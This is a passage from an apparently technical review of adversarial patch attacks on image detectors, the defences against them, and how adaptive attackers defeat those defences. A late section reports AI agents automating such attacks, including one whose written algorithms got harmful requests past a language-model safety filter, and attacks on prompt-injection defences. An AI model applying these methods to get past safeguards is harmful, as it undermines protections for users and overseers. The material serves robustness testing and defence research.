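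Training a detector on faint image changes can also protect it against patches, but the protection varies widely. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary Faster R-CNN detector with one trained this way, using white-box attacks on each. Under a faint whole-image attack, the training raised AP@0.5 for people from 12.25% to 93.31%. It raised AP much less against the cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues, from 36.99% to 55.46%, and barely at all against a larger patch on a T-shirt, from 8.93% to 9.59%.

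### From rectangles to whole garments

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, had already found this weakness in classifiers. Their tests included the patterned eyeglass frames and altered stop signs described earlier. Training on faint changes had limited effect against these attacks, and so did randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

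Wu and colleagues replaced the faint changes with a rectangular occlusion attack, which places a small rectangle with an optimised pattern somewhere in the image. The training program therefore has to find a harmful position as well as harmful colours, and they developed two efficient ways to do this. They reported that the trained classifiers were highly robust to the physical attacks in their tests. These attacks included spectacle frames and scattered stickers, which suggests that the robustness extends beyond the solid rectangles used in training.

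Extending the method to detectors takes a lot of computation, because a street scene may contain a dozen people and the program would have to search for a damaging patch position on each. Li and colleagues instead place a patch at a random point near the middle of each object's box. If the patch were always in the same place, the network could learn to infer the box from the patch. They divide the patch into small squares and attack only the half with the largest gradients, where a change affects the loss most. They use the gradients from a single pass through the network for both the attack and the parameter update, so the training takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

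The share of training objects that carry a patch also matters. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) warns that with too many patches, the detector learns to treat the patch as part of the object and produces more false detections. With too few, it gains little robustness.

Training on patches alone did not protect detectors against patterns that cover a whole garment. When Li and colleagues tried to fix this by doubling the size of the training patches, robustness fell sharply. They guess that the network lacked the capacity to learn from such examples, or that the larger patches hid too much of the object. They therefore kept the patches small and also changed every pixel of the image slightly, by at most 4/255.

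A Faster R-CNN trained this way scored an AP of 60.2% against AdvTexture, a repeating pattern for a whole outfit, and 56.4% against AdvCaT, which resembles ordinary camouflage cloth. The AdvTexture score was 29.7 points higher than that of the best earlier defence. Both attacks were adaptive, and training had included neither kind of pattern.

An attacker can always make a new patch against the trained detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* describes this as a sequence in which a first-order patch fools an ordinary detector, a second-order patch fools a detector trained on first-order patches, and so on. Trying old patches on a newly trained detector is therefore a static test, which doesn't measure resistance to patches made against that detector.

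### Attackers who choose the position

Early attacks fixed the patch in a corner or at the centre of the object. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes how later attacks optimised the patch's position and pattern together, so a patch could appear in places that the detector's training had not covered.

In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested patches against face recognition on 1,000 face images. They found that a pattern optimised for one spot tends to resemble the facial feature there and works only close to that spot. Their attack therefore searches for the pattern and its position together. A small network generates a candidate position and the settings for building a pattern on substitute models, and the attack uses the target model's confidence scores to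 judge each candidate. The patch is not allowed to cover the eyes, nose or mouth.

They then retrained three face-recognition networks on attacked images and attacked the networks again. The table gives the share of faces the networks misidentified. GDPA is an earlier white-box attack that also optimises position.

| Network | Joint search, before | Joint search, after | GDPA, before | GDPA, after |
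|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 96.65% | 93.96% | 100% | 51.49% |
| ArcFace50 | 72.09% | 72.71% | 88.19% | 13.30% |
| CosFace50 | 62.50% | 59.72% | 73.27% | 11.66% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of patch positions. GDPA's patches usually lie on the main facial features, whereas theirs can appear anywhere else on the face, so retraining cannot cover every position. But more than 80% of their patches ended up between the eyebrows or on the forehead, which fits this explanation poorly. The difference may also arise because their attack adapts to the retrained network by querying it again, while it is unclear whether they also retrained GDPA's pattern generator.

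The retraining was also weaker than the formula requires because, by their description, they generated the examples against the original network instead of producing new attacks at every step. The experiment shows that an attacker who searches over position can defeat this kind of retraining on faces. It doesn't show how well the attack would work against a detector trained with continually updated patches in random positions.

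### Filtering by contrast at several scales

Zhang and colleagues combine training with removal in Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which places a filter in front of a detector already trained on faint changes. The filter detects strong contrasts at several scales, because the patches and garment patterns they examined had more of both fine and coarse contrast than ordinary image regions.

The program turns the picture grey and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If a block has the values $a,b$ in its top row and $c,d$ in its bottom row, the program computes

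$$h=\tfrac{b+d-a-c}{2},\quad v=\tfrac{c+d-a-b}{2},\quad g=\tfrac{a+d-b-c}{2},\quad s=\tfrac{a+b+c+d}{2}.$$

The first three measure contrast from left to right ($h$), from top to bottom ($v$) and along the diagonals ($g$). Their combined strength is $\sqrt{h^2+v^2+g^2}$. A plain block has a strength of 0, while a block with 0.2 in its left column and 0.8 in its right has a strength of 0.6. The program averages the strengths of neighbouring blocks and flags places where the average is above 0.17.

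The program then treats the values of $s$ as a new picture, half as wide and half as high, and repeats the calculation to find coarser contrasts. It doubles the threshold each time because $s$ is on a scale twice as large. This procedure is a Haar wavelet transform. Finally, the program blurs every flagged area in the original picture. The method depends on locating each contrast. When Zhang and colleagues instead used a Fourier transform, which analyses the picture as a whole, the score against the cardboard patch was 55.50%, about the same as with training alone.

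Coarse contrasts can include the outline of a distant pedestrian, so the filter might erase the pedestrian. ASD therefore runs the detector on four versions of the picture, one unfiltered and the others filtered to one, two and three levels, and merges the resulting boxes. A hiding attack has to succeed in all four versions, whereas an appearing attack might need to succeed in only one. The detector tests covered only hiding attacks.

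An attacker can get past the filter with a low-contrast pattern, and the training is supposed to help against such patterns. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the contrast strength of the change at level $i$ is at most $2^i\varepsilon$. They conclude that a low-contrast attack must consist of faint changes, which the training covers. But the proof shows only the converse, that faint changes have low contrast. A plain grey square on a black jacket has no contrast inside it, yet it changes every pixel it covers by a large amount. The case for combining the two defences therefore rests on the experiments.

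They tried three adaptive attacks. One followed gradients through the filter and the detector, another added a penalty for contrast, and the last restricted the patch to a narrow band of greys that the filter would not flag. Without adversarial training, the grey patch was the most effective and reduced AP@0.5 to 58.78%. With adversarial training, AP@0.5 was 92.71% against the grey patch and 88.00% against the attack with the contrast penalty, which was then the most effective.

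The next table gives AP@0.5 for Faster R-CNN under adaptive attack, using the strongest attack found in each case.

| Defence | Cardboard patch | T-shirt patch | AdvTexture outfit | AdvCaT outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99% | 8.93% | 0.21% | 0.32% |
| ASD filter alone | 58.78% | 60.16% | 15.86% | 4.71% |
| Training on faint changes alone | 55.46% | 9.59% | 29.08% | 39.59% |
| Both | 88.00% | 62.04% | 70.08% | 54.64% |

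The combination clearly does better than either part and barely lowers the score on clean pedestrian photographs (96.12%, compared with 96.21% for the undefended detector). It takes longer, at 56.8 milliseconds per image instead of 22.5. The advantage depends on the detector. On YOLOv8, ASD with training scored 53.07% against AdvCaT, while Local Gradients Smoothing with the same training scored 60.42%.

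These results are hard to judge for two reasons. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, none of the three attacks replaces the filter's hard threshold with a smooth function, a method Xu and colleagues used against PatchZero. The comparison also omits PBCAT, although four of the five researchers had worked on it, so we don't know how much the filter would add to a detector trained on patches.

Results against static attacks look much better. The filter alone scored 83.75% against a static cardboard patch, 25 points more than under adaptive attack. In videos of people wearing real printed outfits, the combination scored 100% against both AdvTexture and AdvCaT. But those outfits were designed to fool an undefended detector, and adversarial training alone already scored 99.01% and 100%, so the filter had little room to improve the result.

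### A protective frame around the picture

If a printed pattern can suppress a detection, another pattern might restore it. *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adds an 80-pixel-wide patterned border around every image before it reaches the detector. The border covers none of the scene, and the detector needs no retraining.

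The program creates the frame $s$ in competition with a practice patch $t$, and both start as random noise. It adjusts the frame to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big\lVert f(F(P(x,t),s))-f(x)\big\rVert,$$

where $P$ pastes the patch onto people, $F$ adds the frame, and $f(x)$ is the detector's output for the clean picture. In alternate rounds it adjusts the patch to lower the objectness scores while the frame is present. This resembles adversarial training, except that the pixels of the frame change instead of the network's parameters. The whole process took five hours on one graphics card.

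On the INRIA pedestrian photographs, the frame raised YOLOv2's AP under the static cardboard patch from 18.80% to 51.96%, and lowered AP on clean images only from 89.63% to 88.92%. Yu and colleagues then optimised new patches on images that already had the frame, which reduced AP to 44.49%. They concluded that the frame was still effective. It was better than no defence, but the detector still lost about half of its clean score.

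They support the claim with a mathematical argument that an adaptive attacker must solve much the same problem as the one solved to make the practice patch. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the practice patch was the best one possible.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, later trained a frame for YOLOv8 by the same method and attacked it. They optimised adaptive patches for 488 images and got past the frame in 357 of them (73.2%). The search took 105 hours, or about 13 minutes per image. They suggest that the frame is weak because it never changes, so an attacker can learn to work around it. Both results can hold, because the papers used different detectors and a detector with an AP of 44% can still miss many people.

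### Canaries and woodpeckers

Feng and colleagues propose two smaller patterns, which the program inserts into the digital picture near where someone may be hidden. A hiding attack seldom reduces a person's score to zero, so the program can use low scores to find these places. YOLOv8 reports a person only if the score reaches 0.25. The program uses boxes scoring between 0.05 and 0.25 as candidate boxes, because an attack may have suppressed a detection there.

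A canary is a small picture of something unlikely in the scene, such as a zebra. The program optimises its pixels so that the detector recognises it in clean images but misses it near an adversarial patch. If the detector misses the canary, the system raises an alarm. A woodpecker starts as random noise, which the program optimises to make hidden people detectable again. If the detector finds a new person after the woodpecker is added, the system also raises an alarm. If there is no candidate box, the system runs neither test and treats the image as clean.

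In tests on 6,071 unattacked images, the false alarm rate was 4.9% for the canary, 1.4% for the woodpecker and 5.5% for the two together. Feng and colleagues report that their method runs at about ten frames a second. At that speed, a 5.5% rate would mean nearly 2,000 false alarms an hour if the system judged each frame alone.

In their adaptive tests, Feng and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, including every pattern in it. They compared a fixed pattern with a random choice. The randomised canary could be a giraffe, an elephant or a zebra, on the left or right of the candidate box, giving six combinations. The randomised woodpecker could be on either side. Each row covers the same 488 images on YOLOv8.

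| Defence | Images in which the attack got through | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed canary | 338 (69.3%) | 381 hours |
| Randomised canary | 0 | 906 hours |
| One fixed woodpecker | 228 (46.7%) | 333 hours |
| Randomised woodpecker | 0 | 434 hours |

The randomised searches took about 111 minutes per image for the canary and 53 for the woodpecker. A further search on 200 images, using a method for making naturalistic patches, took about two weeks and also found no patch that evaded the defence.

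The 488 failed attempts, with no successes, are good evidence that this particular search rarely works. Its true success rate on similar images is probably below about 0.6%. The failures don't show how often a better search would succeed, and this one seems less thorough than it could have been. The attack on the randomised canary adds up a loss over all six combinations, so each step should need roughly six times as much computation as with a single canary. The search took only 2.4 times as long, which may mean that it ran fewer steps. Randomness can also produce obfuscated gradients, which make the attacker's search fail without making the system robust.

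The zeros also seem to depend on a strict definition of success. If the randomised version uses the same woodpecker as the fixed one, the woodpecker on the left would appear in half of all random draws, so the 228 patches that beat it should succeed about 114 times in 488. A count of zero makes sense if a patch must beat every possible pattern to be counted as successful. That standard is reasonable for video, where the system can draw a new pattern for each frame, because a patch that passes half the time would pass five independent draws only about 3% of the time. For a system that checks a single photograph, the standard overstates the protection.

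An attacker might also avoid the test by pushing the hidden person's score below 0.05, so that no candidate box remains. Feng and colleagues tried this on 40 images, enlarging the patch by 10% whenever the optimisation failed. The average patch grew from 22% of the person's area to 105%, which they consider impractical. A piece of cardboard that size would be, but a patterned outfit already covers most of the body, and they did not test one here.

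## How does an attacker who knows the defence try to beat it?

Several of the defences described so far, such as PatchZero, did worse once the attacker took them into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the designers have completely specified the defence. The attacker may use everything they know about the defence, limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need to test it against a new adaptive attack, because the old one was aimed at a different system.

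### Why assume that the attacker knows?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for people who test defences, requires them to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to attack the full defence end to end. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as the network's weights or the random numbers it draws while running. But they believe a convincing threat model must at least let the attacker query the network and know its architecture and training algorithm.

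Real attackers often know much less about the defence than this section assumes. Someone who prints a patch found on the internet has probably never heard of Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), and Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars show how often attacks fail without inside knowledge. A static test may well be a fair estimate of how well a defence would work against such attackers today.

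That estimate becomes less reliable once the defence is in wide use. An attacker can read the published description, buy the product and try patches on it in private until one works. He can then print as many copies as he likes. If the defence depended on secrecy, the manufacturer would have to replace it in every car or camera already sold.

A static test, which uses ready-made patches, also doesn't show why a defence did well. Patches often fail on a network other than the one they were made for, so almost any change to a system may spoil some of them. Only an attack designed for the changed system can show whether it is harder to fool.

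Making an attack slow to compute also gives little protection. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This applies especially to physical attacks, because the attacker has to compute a patch only once. The searches that beat the defensive frame took 13 minutes, which would hardly deter someone who plans to print the result and carry it around.

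### One objective for the whole system

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues describe how they attacked 13 defences, including their initial ideas, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They read each paper and its source code to find what the defence relied on. Complicated defences often depended on only one or two of their parts, so an attack could concentrate on those. It is usually easy to find what a removal defence relies on. LGS relies on the patch having sharp changes between pixels, and Jedi relies on it having high entropy, so an attacker would look for a patch that works without the relevant feature.

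He then writes the whole defended system into one objective:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(g(A(x,p,l))),\,y\big).$$

As before, $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into the image $x$ at location $l$, $f$ is the recognition network and $y$ is the correct label. The new term $g$ is the defence's processing of the image. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the answer is wrong. A static attack leaves out $g$, so it optimises the patch against the undefended network instead of the system in use.

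The attacker's loss has to be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a better attack. Suppose an attacker must beat both a classifier and a patch alarm. He scores each patch against both, and a positive score means that the patch beats that part. If he maximises the sum, he will prefer a patch that scores 10 against the classifier and −2 against the alarm to one that scores 1 against each, even though the first patch sets off the alarm. Even a perfect optimiser would then return a useless patch. Maximising the smaller of the two scores would avoid this problem. Tramèr and colleagues found inconsistent losses in many of the original tests.

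An attacker can also get past an alarm by picking an ordinary image of a different class and optimising the attacked image until the network's internal features for the two are nearly the same. An alarm that relies on those features then has little to detect.

Tramèr and colleagues kept their attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when the simple version failed, because it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed. Their final attacks were all simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers.

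### When a step has no useful gradient

The objective is only useful if the attacker can work out which changes to the patch raise the loss. Many defences contain a step that prevents this. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and after a tiny increase to 0.521 it still becomes 0.5. The computed gradient is therefore zero, which gives the attacker no information about how to change the pixel.

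The attacker can get past such a step with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the method used against PatchZero, which runs the real defence but computes gradients through a smooth substitute. If the defence changes most images only slightly, so that $g(x)\approx x$, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The approximation at the current image $\hat{x}$ is then

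$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker runs the image through the defence, computes the network's gradient at the processed image, and uses that gradient to change the original image. Suppose the defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.1, and the gradient shows that a brighter pixel would help the attack. The attacker raises the pixel from 0.52 in small steps, and once it passes 0.55 the defence rounds it to 0.6 instead of 0.5.

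The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to matter less over many steps. Athalye and colleagues used the identity function to get past rounding and JPEG compression, which several researchers had proposed as defences. When they used the smooth substitute for the output as well as the gradients, the attack worked much less well or not at all, because the attacker was then optimising against an imitation of the defence.

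### Random steps and long chains

Some defences transform each image at random before classifying it. The gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over many draws:

$$\text{average gradient}=\frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x)+\dots+\nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n},$$

where each of $r_1,\dots,r_n$ stands for one random choice by the defence. This is expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that makes printed patches work from several angles, applied to the defence instead of the camera.

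One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel picture to a random size and places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame, which gives more than 12,000 combinations. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of these combinations, which left the classifier with an accuracy of 32.8%, and had considered a larger attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at each step, so they did not need to go through all of them. This reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in ten out of ten random draws.

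An attacker can beat another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network, by averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step. The defence's designers had tested it against an attack that took a single step along the gradient from a single draw.

Defences that repair an image in many consecutive steps pose a different problem for the attacker. The gradient may shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control as the attacker traces it back through all the steps. DIFFender's full repair is one such chain, since it runs a diffusion model many times in a row. The attacker can use BPDA to replace the entire chain. Athalye and colleagues did this to PixelDefend, an earlier defence that also repairs images with a generative model, and reduced its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

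Alternatively, the attacker can search only among images that the repair step $g$ does not change. He writes the image as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function that produces only such images, so $g(h(z))=h(z)$. He then optimises $z$ instead of the pixels and can leave $g$ out of the calculation.

### Attacks that need no gradients

If gradients still don't help, the attacker can use methods that don't need them. In a score-based attack, the attacker makes many slightly different versions of the input, observes how the system's confidence scores change, and adjusts the input in the direction that seems to help. A decision-based attack uses only the system's final answer.

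These methods need many more queries, but they are useful when a network's output changes abruptly. The k-Winners-Take-All defence was designed to cause such changes. Each layer keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are the largest, so the gradient at one point is of little use for predicting the output a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues list it among five defences for which the choice of optimisation method mattered.

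### How LGS and Digital Watermarking failed

Chiang and colleagues used these ideas against two of the removal defences described earlier. Their basic attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method, repeatedly moves each pixel of the patch by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. They ran it both with and without the defence in the calculation.

Digital Watermarking blacks out dense clusters of pixels that strongly influence the classifier's answer. It chooses which pixels and clusters to remove using hard cut-offs, so Chiang and colleagues attacked it using BPDA with the identity as the substitute. They ran the real defence on each new version of the patch, but computed the next change as if the defence left every pixel unchanged.

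LGS darkens pixels where the brightness changes sharply, according to $\hat{x}=x(1-\lambda g)$, where $g$ is now the normalised sharpness at that pixel. Here Chiang and colleagues simply included the darkening step when computing gradients. The effect is easiest to see for a single pixel. By the product rule,

$$\frac{d\hat{x}}{dx}=(1-\lambda g)-\lambda x\,\frac{dg}{dx}.$$

The term $1-\lambda g$ is the share of a change in brightness that survives the darkening. The other term reflects the extra darkening LGS applies when a change makes the patch sharper. A static attack leaves out both terms and uses a derivative of 1. The adaptive attack includes them, so it is steered towards changes that still have an effect after the darkening. The window threshold in LGS provides no gradient, but the darkening step alone gave the attack enough information.

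The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures.

| Defence | Attack | Patch of 42 by 42 pixels | 52 by 52 | 60 by 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Static | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Adaptive | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | Static | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | Adaptive | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Chiang and colleagues used the same classifiers as the original papers and largely reproduced the published results with the static attack, so the drop is unlikely to come from a faulty copy of the defences. They also allowed patches only in the corners of the picture, where a patch seldom hides the main object.

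Naseer and colleagues had claimed that LGS withstands BPDA. Their result may differ from that of Chiang and colleagues because of the choice of substitute. The identity function is a poor substitute for a step that turns much of a patch black, and Chiang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the real darkening step.

They repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker put the patch anywhere. With patches of 5 by 5 pixels, an undefended classifier's accuracy was 0.4%. LGS raised it to 22.1% under the static attack but only to 0.5% under the adaptive one. Digital Watermarking raised it to 59.3% under the static attack and kept some of that benefit under the adaptive one, scoring 15.6%. With smaller patches of 2 by 2 pixels, neither defence helped under adaptive attack. LGS scored 24.2% and Digital Watermarking 20.2%, compared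 with 25.4% for the undefended classifier.

All these attacks were digital and used a new patch for each picture. A single printed patch would probably do less damage, so the 14% for LGS does not predict its accuracy in the street. But the static result of 78% is clearly weak evidence of its robustness. Chiang and colleagues concluded that patch defences need proofs, and their paper presents the first certified patch defence.

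### Obfuscated gradients and their symptoms

Hard cut-offs, random steps and long chains of computation can all deprive the attacker of a useful gradient while leaving in place the images that fool the model. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients. The attack fails because its search can't find those images, and someone who measures only its success rate will mistake this failure for robustness.

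The designers may not have intended any of this, so Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms to look for, each of which should be impossible if the attack is searching properly.

| Symptom | Why it is a warning |
|---|---|
| An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many | The longer search could have found the same image, so it has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so his gradients must be misleading him |
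| An attack with no limit on the change succeeds less than 100% of the time | The attacker could replace the whole picture with one of another class |
| Random guessing finds harmful images where the gradient attack finds none | The images exist, and the gradients are not leading to them |
| Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate | Every small change is still allowed, and many new ones are available |

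A natural way to apply the last two size checks to patches is to enlarge the patch until it covers the picture. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is faulty. This test would help judge results such as the 488 failed attempts to evade the randomised canary, described in the previous section.

Thermometer encoding shows these symptoms. This defence replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The original paper combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack. But adversarial images made for a different network, without access to the defended one, reduced accuracy to 67%, so the black-box attack was stronger than the white-box attack. When Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a smooth version of the encoding, accuracy fell to 30%.

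Adversarial training alone had kept 47% accuracy under the same limit on changes, so adding the encoding made the network weaker. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had been trained against the designers' attack, which was too weak for the training to help much. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same problem in several defences that included adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence with none of these symptoms may still have misleading gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a variant called imbalanced gradients, in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pushes the attack's search in a poor direction.

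### How many defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training, and their accuracy under attack was only 47% and 15%.

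Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of researchers testing their own defences with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when they attacked 13 defences from leading conferences, they reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the published figure. In most cases, the defended classifier did no better than an ordinary baseline.

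The new attacks on the 13 defences needed no new techniques. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. For 12 of the defences, the designers acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

These counts do not give a failure rate for defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues reported every defence they selected, but they chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas. Both studies also concern attacks that make limited changes to the whole image, rather than patches. But the steps that hid the gradients, such as cut-offs, randomness and generative repair, are also common in patch defences, and the two patch defences that Chiang and colleagues tested failed in the same way.

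No single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Standard sets of attacks do exist, and the best known is AutoAttack, which runs several attacks without tuning by the user. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. AutoAttack is useful as a minimum test, but *Auto-ART* cites an attack designed for imbalanced gradients that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models.

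How a tester combines the results of several attacks also matters. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another on images 31 to 70. Each leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the more effective one for each image leaves only 30%. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting this lower figure, which is closer to the definition of robust accuracy.

### Can language-model agents do the testing?

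The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated dates from before language models could write and run programs. A language model connected to tools, called a language-model agent, can read a defence's code, write an attack, run it and use the result to improve the attack.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents can break defences for image classifiers. The benchmark contains defences from real research code and 24 simplified versions from a course on testing defences. The agent has to alter 1,000 images within a fixed limit, and it breaks a defence if accuracy falls below half of its value on clean images. Several agents together broke 87% of the simplified defences but only 37% of the real ones. On its own, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of the real ones, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%.

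An earlier version of the paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows where the agents got stuck. The best single agent at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to go through four stages for each of 51 real implementations.

| Stage | Implementations that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Compute gradients through the whole defence | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
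| Carry out a many-step attack that breaks the defence | 11 |

In half of the 40 failures, the agent could not get the code into a usable form, so it never attacked the defence. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library. In the other failures, the agents often found no smooth substitute for a step without gradients, and they never worked out how to repair obfuscated gradients.

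The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a failed attempt is weak evidence for a defence, but a successful one is useful. The benchmark covers faint changes to whole images, not patches, and some of its implementations are simplified, so breaking one does not always refute the published defence. The models are also well over a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

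Newer results come mainly from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 received more than 30 published attack algorithms and repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. Its best algorithm got 80% of 40 harmful requests past a safety filter, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. On a different model trained to resist hidden instructions, the agent's algorithms succeeded every time, while existing methods with automatically tuned settings succeeded 82% of the time.

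Most of the improvement came from recombining known methods, and the agent did much worse without the collection. Tramèr and colleagues similarly found that the tools needed against image defences already existed, and that the difficulty was applying them to each case. *Claudini* proposes making automated attacks of this kind the minimum standard for testing a defence.

Automated adaptive attacks are not always strong enough to serve as more than a minimum test of a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested them on defences against prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to take control of an agent. Five defences had almost completely stopped the static attacks, but the adaptive ones regained some success against four of them. When *APEX* (2026) ran AutoDojo on a different language model, however, it did little better than the original static attacks, so APEX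 left it out of its stress tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that skilled people still regularly break language-model defences that automated attacks have failed to break. It also reports that the best method against image defences has usually been for a person to study the defence and write an attack program, which then does the search.

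## Which removal defences hold up when tested side by side?

Designers of removal defences have mostly chosen their own attacks, networks and pictures, so their published scores are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences under the same conditions. Nine are the empirical removal defences LGS, Jedi, Z-Mask, SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard, PAD, NutNet and DIFFender. The other two are certified defences, which the next section explains.

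The benchmark uses 13 attacks, which produced 94 patches against 11 person detectors. Zheng and colleagues pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs, making 94,000 images. In the hiding attacks, every person in the picture carried a patch. Three of the attacks are versions of one method (T-SEA) and two are versions of another, so the set is a little less varied than 13 separate methods would be. Eight of the attacks were run on all 11 detectors, and the other five on only one or two.

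The main comparison uses static attacks with full access to the detector.

### Scores against ready-made patches

The table gives each defence's AP@0.5 for detecting people under hiding attacks. The mean covers all 11 detectors, and the lowest score is from its worst combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% |
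| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% |
| LGS | 71.58% | 29.55% |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12% | 26.59% |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% |
| Jedi | 58.85% | 18.96% |
| Z-Mask | 56.71% | 6.43% |
| DIFFender | 56.23% | 11.98% |

The means of the top three are too close to show which is best. NAPGuard did best on five detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. The differences are clearer in the worst cases, where NutNet is well ahead. NutNet was also among the fastest, while PAD needed about 30 seconds per image. The general type of defence is a poor predictor of the result, since NutNet and DIFFender both rely on generative models and came first and last.

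The undefended score of 30.74% probably makes all the defences look more effective than they are. In a separate comparison, Zheng and colleagues list undefended scores for five of the eight attacks they ran on every detector, and these average 51.92%. Even if the other three attacks had reduced AP to zero, the average over all eight would be about 32%. The defended scores are more consistent, with SAC averaging 60.96% over the same five attacks, almost exactly its overall mean. The 30.74% is therefore probably not an average over the same patches. On the five attacks, NutNet raised AP by about 25 points and SAC by 9, compared with 46 and 30 points when calculated from the table.

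Two of the nine defences lowered YOLOv7's score on patched images. YOLOv7 was the detector least affected by the patches and scored 65.14% without a defence. NutNet lowered this to 63.66% and DIFFender to 56.53%, while the other seven defences raised it. NutNet and DIFFender probably lowered the score because they also erase harmless parts of the picture, which can outweigh the benefit of removing a patch that does little damage. On clean images, NutNet lowered YOLOv7's score from 95.58% to 87.20%, and DIFFender lowered it to 84.26%.

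Zheng and colleagues also tried an appearing attack, using one patch designed to make YOLOv2 report a person in an empty scene. Here AP measures how readily the detector reports the patch as a person, so a lower score is better for the defender. PAD and NutNet reduced it to zero on all six detectors tested. Ad-YOLO barely changed YOLOv2's score, from 35.43% to 35.13%, and raised the scores of the other five detectors. Zheng and colleagues name Ad-YOLO as the only defence that made matters worse, but their figures include other cases, such as DIFFender raising SSD's score from 2.99% to 12.58%. They conclude that the attacker's goal is not the main factor in how well a defence works, but a single patch is weak evidence for that.

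### Precise masks and good protection

Some earlier papers judged a defence by how accurately it located the patch. The usual measure is intersection over union,

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of patch pixels that the mask covers, $FP$ the number of harmless pixels it covers, and $FN$ the number of patch pixels it misses. Suppose a patch has 1,000 pixels. A mask that covers all of them and 3,000 background pixels has an IoU of 25%, but the patch is gone. A mask that covers 600 patch pixels and nothing else has an IoU of 60%, and leaves 40% of the patch in the picture.

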